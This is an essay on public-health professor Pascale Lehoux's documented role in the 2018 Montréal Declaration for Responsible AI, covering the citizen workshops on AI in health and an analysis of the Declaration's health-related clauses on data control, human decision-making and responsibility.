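# Pascale Lehoux and the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI (2018)

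## Who Pascale Lehoux is and what the Declaration's credits record

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (the Declaration) is a set of ten ethical principles that the Université de Montréal published on 4 December 2018, after a year of public consultation. It is meant for anyone who builds, regulates, uses or wants to contest AI, including companies and elected officials. Most of the people who drafted it worked in computer science, philosophy or law, but Pascale Lehoux came from public health. She was, and still is, a professor at the Université de Montréal, where she studies innovation in health care.

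Lehoux first trained as an industrial designer. According to CAHS's *Pascale Lehoux* (2024), a biographical note from the Canadian Academy of Health Sciences, she then earned a doctorate in public health in 1996 and did postdoctoral work in Amsterdam and at Québec's council for health technology assessment. This discipline evaluates drugs, devices and procedures to inform public decisions about them. She began her academic career at the Université de Montréal in 1998 and held the Canada Research Chair in Health Innovations from 2005 to 2015. Since August 2023 she has been Scientific Vice-President of the Institut national d'excellence en santé et services sociaux (INESSS), the Québec institute that does such assessments today.

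The Declaration's credits list another chair for Lehoux, on Responsible Innovation in Health (RIH), her team's framework for judging health innovations by their health, social, economic, organisational and environmental value. An article with Lehoux as corresponding author describes RIH as drawing attention to the features an innovation should have and to what it may bring to health systems. Her seven-year research programme on RIH, In Fieri, had funding from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. From 2018 to 2022 she also co-chaired research at OBVIA, a Québec-based observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology.

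None of this includes much about the Declaration. The CAHS note, INESSS's *Pascale Lehoux* and ISPOR's *Pascale Lehoux, PhD* don't mention it. These biographies are short and selective, so the omission proves little, but it leaves the project's own reports and credits as the evidence for her part.

### From seven values to ten principles

The project began with a forum on the socially responsible development of AI, which the Université de Montréal and Québec's public research funds held in Montréal on 2 and 3 November 2017. When it ended, the organisers presented a short preliminary version of the Declaration, based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility.

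The organisers use "value" to mean something worth caring about and "principle" to mean a statement of what people should do about it. Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) give two examples in *Démarche et méthodologie*, the first part of the project's final report. The value of well-being leads to the principle that we must increase the well-being of sentient beings, and the value of autonomy to the principle that we must respect the autonomy of moral beings. They add that the drafters deliberately kept the preliminary version schematic because it was meant only to start a public discussion, and that simple wording nearly everyone could accept left the public room to interpret and complete it.

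That discussion began in February 2018. The organisers called it co-construction because citizens, experts and interest groups were to develop the principles and recommendations together. In June the project published an interim report under its own name, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018), which counted about fifteen workshops in three months and more than 500 participants. More sessions followed in the autumn, with students, union members and people from the cultural sector. The final report gives the same two figures for the whole period from February to October, so it is unclear how many people the autumn sessions added. The university launched the finished text on 4 December.

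The Declaration grew from seven values in its first version to ten principles in its last. Five values carried over under the same or nearly the same names: well-being, autonomy, privacy (now with intimacy), democracy (now democratic participation) and responsibility. Justice became two principles, diversity inclusion and equity, which address separate worries that workshop participants had raised: that biased systems would discriminate, and that the benefits of AI would reach only some people. Prudence and sustainable development were new, though the organisers had already listed both in June as concerns that might call for principles of their own.

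Knowledge is no longer a separate principle in the final Declaration, which covers digital literacy under autonomy and access to knowledge under equity. Transparency was a candidate for a separate principle in June but never became one. By the final report, the organisers had renamed it explicability or justifiability, and the demand for it became part of the democratic participation principle.

Solidarity, the remaining addition, is harder to trace. It appears in neither the June list of candidates nor the final report's version of that list. The closest match in the workshop summaries is a call to keep good human relationships between professionals and the people they serve, which the organisers had filed under well-being. Solidarity may have grown out of that call, but this is a guess.

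The workshops alone did not produce the ten principles. Dilhac and Abrassart write that the final version came from reflection that drew on the workshop results and also sought to cover the priority issues, balance the values against one another and keep the whole coherent. They add that no ready-made formula exists for such a choice. The name lists are the main evidence of who made it.

### Where Lehoux's name appears

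The lists are spread across several documents. The interim report and the first part of the final report name committees and working groups. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the final English text, has a credits page. An undated web page, Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, describes the project's organisation somewhat differently.

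| List | Source | Names | Lehoux on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific committee of the 2017 forum | Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable | 10 | No |
| Drafters of the preliminary version | Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable | 9 | Yes |
| Workshop participants who agreed to appear | Dilhac and Abrassart | about 220 | Yes |
| Scenario writers | Dilhac and Abrassart | 9 | No |
| Co-construction team | Dilhac and Abrassart | 38 | No |
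| Research and analysis team | Dilhac and Abrassart | 10 | No |
| Experts consulted | Dilhac and Abrassart | 16 | No |
| Directors of the final report | Dilhac and Abrassart | 3 | No |
| Scientific team for the final text | Montréal Declaration Responsible AI | 18 | Yes |
| Scientific team | Université de Montréal | 14 | Yes |
| Consulted experts | Université de Montréal | 18 | Yes |
| Leaders of analysis and recommendations | Université de Montréal | 3 | Yes |

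A footnote in the interim report is the clearest evidence that Lehoux worked on a text. It names the nine members of the scientific committee in charge of drafting the preliminary version: the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Joëlle Pineau, the philosophers Marc-Antoine Dilhac, Peter Railton and Christine Tappolet, the ethicist Martin Gibert, the law professor Vincent Gautrais, Guillaume Chicoisne of the Montréal data-science institute IVADO, and Lehoux. The final report lists the same nine. Lehoux is the only one whose listed post is in a health field. The preliminary version was deliberately thin, and the organisers expected later versions to go beyond it.

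All nine are also among the 18 people listed on the credits page of the final text. That page attributes the writing to a multidisciplinary team from several universities, drawing on the citizen consultation and on dialogue with experts and stakeholders. The names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't indicate how much each person contributed.

Lehoux also appears on the participant list, which covers people who attended workshops in Québec or Paris and agreed to have their names printed. They make up fewer than half of the 500 or more who took part. The list doesn't give employers, dates or tables (the small discussion groups into which each workshop divided), so it shows that Lehoux attended, but not whether she discussed health or came more than once.

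The final report credits her with no other role. It does not list her among the experts consulted, the members of the teams that ran and analysed the workshops, or the writers of the scenarios, the short stories about Québec in 2025 that opened the workshop discussions. The university's web page, however, includes her among the consulted experts and, more importantly, names her as one of three leaders of "Analysis and Recommendations", beside Dilhac and the design professor Christophe Abrassart.

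The web page lists three leaders of the analysis and a working group of ten people under them. The final report lists the same ten as the research and analysis team, so it seems to have included the working group and left out the leaders. If so, Lehoux co-directed the analysis, and a group made up largely of graduate students carried it out.

The expert lists differ more. Eleven names appear in both, seven only on the web page, including Lehoux's, and five only in the report. The lists seem to have been compiled at different times or by different rules. The web page describes the ten principles, so its text dates from the end of the project or later, and there is no obvious reason to trust it less than the report. Lehoux's absence from the report's lists is therefore weak evidence that she did not do the work. But readers cannot tell from the title "leader" how many meetings she attended,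 which recommendations she shaped or whether she wrote any of them.

### Whether her research team took part

Lysanne Rivard, a research professional on Lehoux's team, is not on the Declaration's participant list. In April 2018, while the workshops were under way, In Fieri's *L'innovation en santé vous passionne ?* (2018) invited entrepreneurs, clinicians, engineers and designers to hour-long interviews about responsible innovation in health. The notice names Lehoux as head of the team and Rivard as the contact.

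The Declaration's credits include Hassane Alami, the most likely member of Lehoux's team to have taken part. *Can we innovate responsibly during a pandemic?*, which Lehoux, Alami and colleagues wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, lists Alami as a postdoctoral fellow at INESSS and In Fieri. The two had also published *Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment* with colleagues in July 2020, on what AI would mean for the agencies that assess health technologies. Alami has since become an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal, according to IVADO's *Hassane Alami*.

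However, all of that evidence documents a working relationship from July 2020, after the workshops, and doesn't show that one existed in 2018. Alami may have come to the workshops independently and joined In Fieri afterwards.

The participant list includes a Marie-Pierre Gagnon, and someone of the same name co-wrote the 2020 paper. They are probably the same person, though the list gives no affiliations to confirm it. Even if they are, co-writing a paper two years later would not make Gagnon a member of the team. The other four people who wrote the pandemic brief, including Rivard, are not on the list. Their absence is only weak evidence that they did not take part, because the list omits more than half of the participants.

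Colleagues from Lehoux's school are easier to find than members of her team. According to the university's web page, Lise Gauvin, dean of the School of Public Health, led the evaluation of the project's process and impact. Bryn Williams-Jones, another named participant, directs a department at the same school (Williams-Jones, 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*), but not Lehoux's department. It is fair to say that Lehoux and the dean of her school both had roles in the Declaration, but the lists do not show that Lehoux's research team contributed as a team.

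### Who led the work, and who wrote which clause

Others led the project as a whole. The final report calls Dilhac the project's instigator and the head of the committee that developed the Declaration. Dilhac and Abrassart were the scientific co-directors of the co-construction, and Nathalie Voarino, then a doctoral candidate in bioethics, was the scientific coordinator. These three directed the final report, and Dilhac and Abrassart wrote its first part. All three are among the 18 people credited in the final text.

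Several people in the credits besides Lehoux, the professor of public health, could have contributed a clause about health to the Declaration. Catherine Régis, also one of the 18, held a Canada Research Chair in health law and policy. She had served on the forum's scientific committee and attended workshops, and the final report lists her as a consulted expert. Voarino was training in bioethics. A philosopher or a computer scientist could also have proposed a sentence about patients, particularly after months of workshops in which members of the public discussed medical AI.

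The credits show who belonged to the team but not who wrote which parts of the text. Without a drafter's own account of the writing, or a working draft with names attached, no clause can safely be attributed to Lehoux or anyone else. In the abstract of a talk, *Que pouvons-nous attendre de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable*, Régis (2022) described the result collectively, as a declaration of principles and policy recommendations that "emerged" from a vast consultation of experts, citizens and stakeholders.

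## What citizens said about AI in health at the 2018 workshops

Participants in the winter 2018 workshops discussed AI at 45 tables. Twelve tables discussed health, more than any other sector, followed by smart cities and connected objects with 11, education with nine, justice and predictive policing with eight, and work with five. *Rapport des résultats des ateliers de coconstruction de l'hiver* (Voarino, Vézy and colleagues, 2018), the third part of the project's final report, describes the participants' concerns and proposals.

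The organisers give two spans for the workshops, one of three months and one from February to October. The difference doesn't affect the health results, because all 45 tables met in the winter. The Montréal Declaration's calendar, *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*, fits the three-month span better. It lists 14 workshops, cafés and class sessions between 16 February and 27 April, then a handful of events in the autumn.

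### How a workshop ran

Many of the sessions were citizen cafés, three-hour meetings in public libraries that anyone could attend. Dilhac and Abrassart describe a typical afternoon, which began with a half-hour introduction to AI and its ethical issues. People then sat at three or four tables of six to ten, each with a theme and a facilitator. They read a scenario set in Québec in 2025 and spent an hour discussing the ethical and social issues it raised. Then they wrote the headline and first paragraph for the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020, announcing an important step Québec had taken towards responsible AI. They stayed at one table throughout so that the discussion could go deeper, whereas people in an ordinary "world café" change tables at intervals.

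Citizens met with experts and interest groups in full-day workshops at an arts and technology centre in Montréal and a museum in Québec City. Teams spent the morning naming issues for 2025 and the afternoon writing recommendations for 2018–2020, such as a regulation, a label or a research programme. The organisers took this order from strategic foresight, in which people picture a near future and then work back to what to do now to reach a better one.

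At a library table discussing self-driving cars, participants wrote questions on sticky notes, talked for about 45 minutes and voted with coloured stickers on which issues to keep. Every table chose two or three priorities and linked them to the seven principles of the preliminary version. If an issue matched none of the seven, participants could propose an addition.

Dilhac and Abrassart anticipated two old objections to public participation: that ordinary people know too little, and that demagogues can play on their prejudices. They responded by mixing people of different backgrounds, giving them reliable information first, moderating the discussion and repeating the exercise in many small groups. They were also wary of experts, whom they considered prone to overconfidence about their own fields, and they had experts join the tables as citizens.

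### Four stories about health in 2025

Four of the 18 scenarios the team used between February and May were about health. In one, an insurer uses a man's personal data to ask him to change his lifestyle, and participants have to consider whether he can refuse without being penalized. In another, an experienced hospital doctor's diagnosis partly differs from an algorithm's.

The third story is about Soline, who is 80 and lives at home with a companion robot called Vigilo. According to the Université de Montréal web page, the robot prepares her pills, talks with her and monitors the progress of her dementia, and her family can check every interaction at any time. Participants at one table asked whether relatives and medical staff would still be responsible for her care, and whether Soline wanted her family to know everything. Voarino and colleagues quote a participant, apparently discussing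 the same story, who accepted the idea of a robot nurse but objected that no one had considered what the grandmother wanted.

The fourth story, the digital twins, is the only health scenario that Dilhac and Abrassart print in full. On 10 March 2025, Olivier gets a phone notification that one of his 126 digital twins has just been diagnosed with depression. Here a digital twin is another person with the same biological characteristics and a similar health profile, though elsewhere the term often means a computer model of a person or machine.

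Health Canada has collected all his health data since December 2023. His phone supplies his daily steps and hours of sleep. Alphabet and Baidu have sold the data from his public social media posts, and the health system adds his past illnesses and genetic predispositions. A "global health cloud" run by the World Health Organization combines all this with data on the rest of the population. It uses clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar people together without predefined labels.

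Health Canada's algorithm then recommends that Olivier go to a specialised mental health centre for preventive treatment, work less than 40 hours a week and exercise more. He ignores this advice because he is in the middle of a contract that matters a great deal for his career. Over the next few months he learns that 25 of his twins have received a similar diagnosis, and the story ends there.

Twenty-five out of 126 is about one in five, but the writers don't give a rate for the general population, so participants couldn't have worked out how much the news should worry Olivier. The omission may have been useful for discussion. Voarino and colleagues report a dilemma, particularly in health, between a patient's right to know every prediction and the right not to know, which seemed strongest when a prediction was alarming and uncertain.

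### What the health tables put first

The table below shows how many workshop tables linked a priority issue to each principle. The last column gives Voarino and colleagues' totals minus the health tables.

| Principle in the preliminary version | Health tables (of 12) | Tables in other sectors (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 10 | 19 |
| Privacy | 9 | 16 |
| Well-being | 6 | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 21 |
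| Knowledge | 4 | 17 |
| Justice | 4 | 17 |
| Democracy | 1 | 15 |

Responsibility and privacy stand out in health, and autonomy is lower than one might expect given how much patient consent matters. This may be partly because participants at the health tables put many concerns under privacy that could also have gone under autonomy. They asked how patients could keep control of their data, or even own it, and how to stop companies from trading in it. They also worried about hacking and about the reuse of old data for a new purpose.

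Voarino and colleagues discuss only one principle in detail for each sector, and for health they chose privacy. Responsibility was the tables' most frequent priority, but only scattered quotations show what they meant by it. One table discussing Vigilo wanted to sort out the shared and possibly conflicting duties of governments, professionals, patients, companies, researchers and managers. A table discussing the digital twins held that algorithms should only advise, never decide. Another, discussing the hospital story, asked how doctors could keep their expertise and independence, and keep talking to their patients.

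Only one table made democracy a priority, but the issue may have mattered at others. A group that discussed the digital twins in February wanted people to own their private data and to share it under rules adopted by democratic vote. Voarino and colleagues warn that an issue could come up, and matter, without a table making it a priority.

The researchers coded the discussions with NVivo, a program for sorting text by theme. They sorted the issues into 12 categories that could overlap. They assigned each proposal to only one of 11 categories, which made it possible to count the proposals. The count of 190 includes only proposals that participants at a table had agreed on and written on their poster. Ideas that people only discussed informed the analysis but were not counted.

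The categories were partly a matter of judgement, as the analysts acknowledge for the issues. In June, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable called the analysis preliminary and included a category for public policies and guidelines. The final report no longer had that category and had a new one for insurance and contracts, but the total was still 190.

### Forty-six proposals for health

The health tables produced 46 of the 190 proposals.

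| Kind of proposal | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 11 | A legal right to see the data collected about oneself |
| Institutions and other responsible parties | 9 | An independent ombudsman for disputes between patients and doctors |
| Evaluation of AI | 8 | Certification of health robots before use |
| Training | 6 | Continuing education on the relationship between doctor, patient and AI |
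| Codes of ethics or conduct | 4 | A "Hippocratic oath 2.0" |
| Research programmes | 4 | Studies of how a person's socioeconomic situation affects an AI's diagnoses |
| Professional frameworks and internal policies | 2 | A record, open to the patient, of who has seen their data and when |
| Public participation | 1 | A public debate on data security before any bill |
| Digital tools | 1 | An interactive electronic consent form |

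Some of the legal proposals were about who would benefit from medical AI. One table wanted the law on universal access to care to cover every AI development in health. Participants also suggested a law to settle whether and how Québec's public health insurer would cover AI innovations. Others wanted the province's regulator of doctors to make a rule that human judgement prevails over AI.

Participants at several tables wanted someone to keep checking algorithms once they were in use. They suggested committees to review an AI's errors, a place to appeal its decisions, and a requirement that the health system periodically re-evaluate its algorithms and publish the results. These ideas, like the one about insurance coverage, are close to health technology assessment, the field in which Lehoux trained, though nothing in the reports connects them with her.

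The most specific proposal was for doctors to make their own diagnosis before looking at the algorithm's. This was meant to protect their independence, and it addresses a problem with the rule that humans should decide, because a doctor who has already seen the algorithm's answer may simply go along with it. The new Hippocratic oath had a similar purpose and would involve a health professional in every recommendation, so that no patient received one from an algorithm alone.

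Voarino and colleagues admit that nobody could carry out all the proposals and that some contradict each other. For example, some health participants wanted a government centre to anonymise health data so that companies could not misuse it. A participant elsewhere in the workshops called confidentiality a myth and said that people had tried anonymising data and it hadn't worked.

According to the analysts, every table agreed on three kinds of measure: laws, training for all, and independent bodies to oversee AI. But the health posters contain only six training proposals, so at most six of the 12 tables can have made training a priority. The claim may still be true if it includes ideas that people discussed but left off the posters. The analysts' other general conclusion, that participants leaned towards government by the state, fits the health results better, since no health table put forward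 financial incentives for companies, or insurance and contracts, as a priority.

### Who sat at the tables, and what the counts hide

Men and women took part in nearly equal numbers. Dilhac and Abrassart report that a large majority of participants were aged 19 to 34 and educated beyond secondary school. Most were therefore about fifty years younger than Soline, and few people with little schooling took part, although they may find a consent form or a predicted diagnosis hardest to deal with. The organisers recruited partly through university faculties and research centres, but they say the libraries' local efforts did the most to reach the general public.

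The chart of men and women covers only 227 of the more than 500 participants. The June report has the same figures, so the organisers don't seem to have added anyone who took part in the autumn.

A discussion at the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre in Montréal, suggests that the points raised depended heavily on who took part. Secondary-school students and retirees from the neighbourhood discussed a scenario about a smart refrigerator. They raised cooking as a way of showing affection, with its "touch of love", and Dilhac and Abrassart note that this had not come up in the other types of consultation on the same scenario. A different set of people might have raised an equally new point about the digital twins.

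Counting by table gives a table of six the same weight as a table of ten, and it leaves out people who argued against the priorities their group settled on. The numbers are also small, and responsibility came ahead of privacy by only one table in health. The health column above adds up to 39, but 12 tables with at most three priorities each could have named only 36 issues, so the analysts must have counted some issues under more than one principle.

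The stories also influenced which issues people prioritised. At least five of the 12 health tables discussed the digital twins, a story in which the state gathers a man's medical records, genetic data and social media posts. Dilhac and Abrassart give data confidentiality as an example of the issues it raises, and privacy came second in health. Their example for a story about a company replacing workers with AI was the fair sharing of productivity gains, and all five work tables made justice a priority. But the stories didn't determine every choice. The self-driving car story was also meant to raise justice, through the sharing of the street, and only four of the 11 smart-city tables chose justice, although those tables had other stories to discuss.

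All four health scenarios are about predicting, monitoring or diagnosing one person, and none covers topics such as hospital waiting lists or drug research. The results are good evidence of what these participants thought about such cases, but much weaker evidence of what Quebecers as a whole wanted from AI in health.

### The objections that the organisers recorded

Dilhac and Abrassart report in their introduction that participants and observers also questioned the project itself. Some asked what a declaration could change, who was writing it, and whether it was a rather vain exercise for academics when there were already plenty of manifestos on AI ethics. Others went further and asked whether setting ethical rules for AI amounted to endorsing it, along with a view of society that treats social questions as technical problems. Some doubted that public institutions were able, or even willing,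 to regulate such profitable technologies.

The organisers reply that none of these is a bad question, and that the doubts rest on past cases that damaged trust in new technologies and their promoters. They promise to be more open about their own process. But they ask the critics to join the deliberation rather than undermine the effort, because, they say, deploring the effects of AI will not stop innovation or change its course.

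This is a fair answer to people who would rather only criticise, but it is less convincing on endorsement. Participants were free to say that AI wasn't always desirable, and some did. Dilhac and Abrassart also discuss a medical chatbot called Melody and ask whether society should pay for such tools or train more doctors instead. But the exercise ended with a front page about an initiative for the responsible deployment of AI. A group that wanted no robot in Soline's home could have written about a ban, but the instructions encouraged them to write about deployment.

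### Lehoux's own research on scenarios

Lehoux had worked with stories about the future before the Declaration. *Examining the ethical and social issues of health technology design* (Lehoux, Gauthier and colleagues, 2014) describes a planned three-year study in which members of the public would discuss health technologies that might appear within 25 years. The team prepared three video clips and six short stories on three themes: enhancement technologies for teenagers, preventive treatment for adults at genetic risk, and ageing in a high-tech world. Forty people were to meet in four workshops, then join 25 more in an online forum.

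Lehoux's work clearly resembles the Declaration's workshops, and its theme of ageing is close to Vigilo, but the purposes differ. Lehoux and colleagues wanted to find out how people reason about whether a technology is desirable, and whether scenarios help them do so critically. They treated disagreement as useful, citing a study of a citizen panel in which persistent disagreement had led members towards more creative solutions. The Declaration's organisers wanted recommendations, and they counted what each table agreed on. *Assessment of a multimedia-based prospective method to support public deliberations* (Lehoux, Jimenez-Pernett and colleagues, 2016) evaluated the team's method, drawing on a survey of participants.

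No source credits Lehoux with any part in designing the method used at the 2018 workshops, though she was on the list of participants and had the relevant experience. Dilhac and Abrassart credit the design of their full-day workshops to the Lab Ville Prospective, the Université de Montréal group that Abrassart co-directed. The scenario work by Lehoux and colleagues could have influenced the workshops through two of her co-authors. Bryn Williams-Jones, who co-wrote both articles, attended the workshops. Philippe Gauthier, the industrial design professor who co-wrote the 2014 article, is probably the Philippe Gauthier who published with Abrassart on library design in 2015. But scenario methods were widely used by 2018, and Lehoux and colleagues credit their own to a Dutch team.

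## What the Declaration says about health

Health comes up only in the Declaration's preamble and in its clauses, the numbered sentences under each principle. Three of the 62 clauses in the final English text, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, mention health by name. None of the ten principles is about health, even though health had more workshop tables than any other sector. Health also isn't one of the four themes of the policy recommendations, which are algorithmic governance, digital literacy, the digital inclusion of diversity and ecological sustainability.

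### The three clauses that name health

Under clause 1.1, part of the well-being principle, AI systems (AIS) must help people improve their health, as well as their living and working conditions. An AIS is any software, connected object or robot that uses AI algorithms. Under clause 1.4, a system may cause some ill-being if it brings people greater well-being than they could otherwise reach. A screening program that worries many patients but finds cancers early might meet this condition, although under clause 1.5 the use of AIS should not add to people's stress or anxiety.

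The Declaration's only clause about health systems is 4.4, under the solidarity principle. It requires health systems that use AI to take into account the importance of a patient's relationships with family and staff. Because the clause only requires them to consider these relationships, a hospital could do so and still automate the consultation.

Under clause 8.2, part of the prudence principle, it is "prudent" to restrict access to the algorithm of an AIS that people are very likely to misuse in a way that endangers public health or safety. A program that could help someone design a poison might qualify. "Prudent" is softer than the "must" of clauses 1.1 and 4.4, perhaps because AI research should remain open to all under clause 5.10.

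### General clauses that apply to care

Clause 4.3 goes further than 4.4, in that AIS should not replace people in duties that require good human relationships, but should make those relationships easier. The Declaration doesn't list these duties. Taking someone's blood pressure probably isn't one and telling them they have cancer probably is, but much of nursing falls in between.

Clause 3.6 gives everyone, including patients, extensive control over how their personal data are collected, used and disseminated. Services may not require people to give up that control to gain access, so a clinic couldn't refuse a patient an AI diagnosis because she won't let a company keep her scan. Clause 3.7 adds that people should be free to donate data to research organisations. The global health cloud in the digital twins scenario would be hard to defend under these clauses unless Olivier had a real say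 in what went into it.

Giving people control over their data can create problems for hospitals, which need old records. *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* (Gibert, 2018) summarises an online questionnaire that 83 people answered alongside the workshops. An overwhelming majority thought that people own their data and should be able to erase them, but according to the summary, erasure should not interfere with health services. Clause 3.6 has no such exception, though the word "extensive" presumably allows for less than total control.

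Under clause 5.2, people should be able to get a justification, in language they understand, for any AIS decision that affects their life, quality of life or reputation. The justification should give the most important factors and take the form we would expect from a human making the same kind of decision. A patient could therefore expect to hear that a tumour's size and growth led to a recommendation for surgery, but not to see the mathematics. The system's creators, however, must be able to understand how it works (5.1). Taken literally, this rules out medical decisions by a system whose workings nobody understands, however accurate it is.

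Under clause 8.3, an AIS must meet strict requirements for reliability, security and integrity before anyone sells it or gives it away, and the tests must not endanger lives or harm anyone's quality of life. Few clinical trials could meet that condition, so the drafters probably had earlier tests in mind. Participants at several workshop tables also wanted someone to keep checking algorithms after their introduction. The Declaration partly provides for this, since people must at all times be able to verify that an AIS does what it is meant to do (5.7) and must report errors to the authorities and those affected (5.4).

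Clause 9.2 requires a human to make the final decision when it affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, and says the decision should be free and informed. But the rule applies only "where time and circumstance permit", which allows exceptions for emergencies and possibly for much else. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night could argue that its circumstances don't permit a human decision.

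### What is new since the preliminary version

The preliminary version of the Declaration, which Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable reprinted in June 2018, didn't mention health. It had a short preamble and one sentence for each of its seven values. According to that preamble, machines would soon be able to keep people company, like a relative or a friend. According to the final preamble, they can also take care of people, and better health is among the benefits of AI.

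| Final text | Nearest statement in the preliminary version |
|---|---|
| Help people improve their health (1.1) | AI should ultimately aim at the well-being of all sentient beings |
| Extensive control over personal data (3.6) | Users should have access to their personal data |
| Freedom to donate data to research (3.7) | None |
| Protection of human relationships, including in care (4.3, 4.4) | None |
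| Justifiable decisions (5.2) | Users should have access to the types of information an algorithm uses |
| Restricted access to dangerous algorithms, testing before release (8.2, 8.3) | Those developing AI should work against its risks |
| Final decision by a human (9.2) | AI development should responsibly control the autonomy of computer systems |
| No blame for harm by a reliable system (9.5) | None |

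The organisers trace some of the additions to the workshops by theme, not by clause. Dilhac and Abrassart's list of themes includes prudence, which covers clauses 8.2 and 8.3, and justifiability, which covers clause 5.2.

Solidarity is not on their list, although participants had worried about the dehumanisation of care and the loss of the bond between doctor and patient. Clauses 4.3 and 4.4 address similar concerns. Gibert, one of the drafters, matches the old principles with the new ones and pairs solidarity with justice. That pairing fits clause 4.6, on sharing risks more fairly, better than it fits the clauses on relationships. The principle may well have had more than one origin.

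The call for a human to make the final decision became narrower during 2018. In June, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable reported that most participants wanted this whatever the application, and gave medical diagnosis as an example. In the final report, Dilhac and Abrassart attribute the same view to the majority, but only when fundamental interests are at stake. Clause 9.2 has a similar condition, as well as the exception for time and circumstance. That exception may come from questionnaire respondents who pointed out that certain decisions are urgent, or the drafters may have wanted a rule that hospitals could follow.

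### Soline and Vigilo

The workshop scenario about the companion robot Vigilo shows how the clauses work together. Vigilo regularly sends predictions about the health of Soline, who is 80, to her family. It could predict that her dementia will soon make it unsafe for her to live alone, and report this to a daughter.

Several clauses support using the robot. It prepares Soline's pills, which fits 1.1. If it lets her stay in her own home, it also serves the autonomy principle, which aims to give people more control over their lives. AIS should reduce isolation (4.1), and 4.4 is a reason to keep her family involved.

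The reports to her family are harder to justify. Soline should have extensive control over who receives her data (3.6), but she has little control if her relatives can check every interaction. Clause 3.1 protects personal spaces from intrusion, and a home is the obvious example. But the clause refers to spaces "in which people are not subjected to surveillance", which could mean only the spaces that are still free of it.

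The conflict between clauses 4.4 and 3.6 is smaller than it looks, because 4.4 requires health systems to consider family relationships but gives relatives no right to see medical data. Soline could therefore decide what Vigilo reports and whether to tell her daughter the rest herself. This also follows the drafters' advice to interpret the principles consistently and let each one limit the others.

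But this solution only works while Soline can choose. As her dementia progresses, she may stop understanding what she is agreeing to, and no clause covers who may then consent for her or whether her earlier wishes still count. No clause covers a right not to know either, so it is unclear whether Vigilo should tell Soline about the prediction at all. Clause 2.6, which warns against imitating a human voice or appearance in ways that confuse people, would need a stricter reading for Soline than for her daughter.

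Clause 9.2 protects Soline less than one might expect. A prediction isn't a decision, so the robot can send it without anyone's approval. If the family then moves her into a care home, a human has made the final decision, as the clause requires, but that human could be her daughter or a doctor rather than Soline herself. The workshop participant who objected that nobody had considered what the grandmother wanted could still make the same objection.

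Whether Vigilo breaks clause 4.3 depends on whether it replaces a person. The robot is an addition if a nurse keeps visiting, but a replacement if the health service cancels the visits. The clause is less helpful when no nurse is available. Questionnaire respondents were divided on whether to entrust a vulnerable person to an AI. Gibert reports that some would accept it for entertainment but not for care, and others if there was no alternative, while several feared that families would use it to escape their duties.

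No principle ranks above another, so neither side can win the argument by citing a higher one. But circumstances can give one principle more weight. The daughter could argue that the danger of a fall makes well-being more important here, and Soline could reply that privacy should come first in her own home. Dilhac and Abrassart defend the lack of a ranking, arguing that such dilemmas have no single, final solution and that a fixed order would favour some values at the expense of others, such as security over freedom. This is reasonable for a general declaration, but someone must then judge each case, and the drafters don't say who should judge Soline's.

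### Who answers for a reliable system that does harm

Suppose a hospital uses a well-tested system that reads 95 scans out of 100 correctly. A doctor uses it as its makers intended, agrees with its result that a scan is clear, and sends home a patient who turns out to have cancer.

Under clause 9.1, only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AIS's recommendations. Under clause 9.2, a human takes the final decision, so the doctor would seem to be responsible. But under clause 9.5, if an AIS causes harm after it has proved reliable and been used as intended, "it is not reasonable to place blame" on those involved in its development or use. The doctor used the system, so the same principle seems both to hold the doctor responsible and to excuse them.

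One way to reconcile the clauses is to separate responsibility from blame. The doctor would then owe the patient an explanation and help in putting things right, but would not be at fault. Another is to limit 9.5 to harm that a machine causes directly, such as when a robot hands out the wrong pill. The doctor would then remain fully responsible for the missed cancer, even if no doctor could have spotted the mistake. The first reading is fairer and fits the wording better, but the glossary defines neither "responsible" nor "blame". No clause mentions compensation either, so the patient could end up with only an apology.

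There is still a good case for 9.5. Every diagnostic test is sometimes wrong, and it seems unfair to blame an engineer or a doctor who did everything properly. People may also report errors more readily if they don't expect to be blamed. One workshop participant thought it was more important to know how to prevent problems than whom to sue when they happen.

But the clause depends heavily on the word "reliable", which the Declaration's glossary defines loosely. Under this definition, a reliable system performs its task as expected with a probability of success between 51% and 100%, so a diagnostic system that was wrong 49 times out of 100 could qualify.

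The Declaration describes this range as strictly better than chance, but that is true only when there are two equally likely answers. If one person in 100 has a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 99% of the time and misses every patient. Such a program arguably doesn't do the job it was designed for, and 8.3 requires strict reliability before release. However, the Declaration gives no figure for "strict", and 9.5 doesn't depend on meeting that requirement. It also doesn't specify who has to prove that a system is reliable, or whether the system must be reliable for the kind of patient it harmed or only on average.

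The gap in responsibility is widest in an emergency, when there may be no time for a human to decide. Only humans can be responsible under 9.1, but in that case no human made the decision, and 9.5 excuses the people who built the system or switched it on.

The responsibility principle in the preliminary version asked those involved in developing AI to take responsibility by working against its risks. In the final text, that duty falls mainly under the prudence principle, and 9.5 protects developers from blame. According to Gibert, developers, companies and the government were perhaps the most frequent answers when the questionnaire asked who was responsible for the consequences of AI development. The question was broader than 9.5, so respondents might still have accepted the clause, but their answers give it little support.

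Other questionnaire respondents objected to the idea behind 9.2. They argued that AI might become more accurate and less biased than people, so a doctor who overrules it could do more harm than good. One proposed that the machine decide, because it can weigh many factors quickly, and that a human always take responsibility for the result. That would keep 9.1 and drop 9.2. It would also make someone answer for decisions they had no part in, which is hard to defend unless that person at least chose to use the system and could have stopped it.

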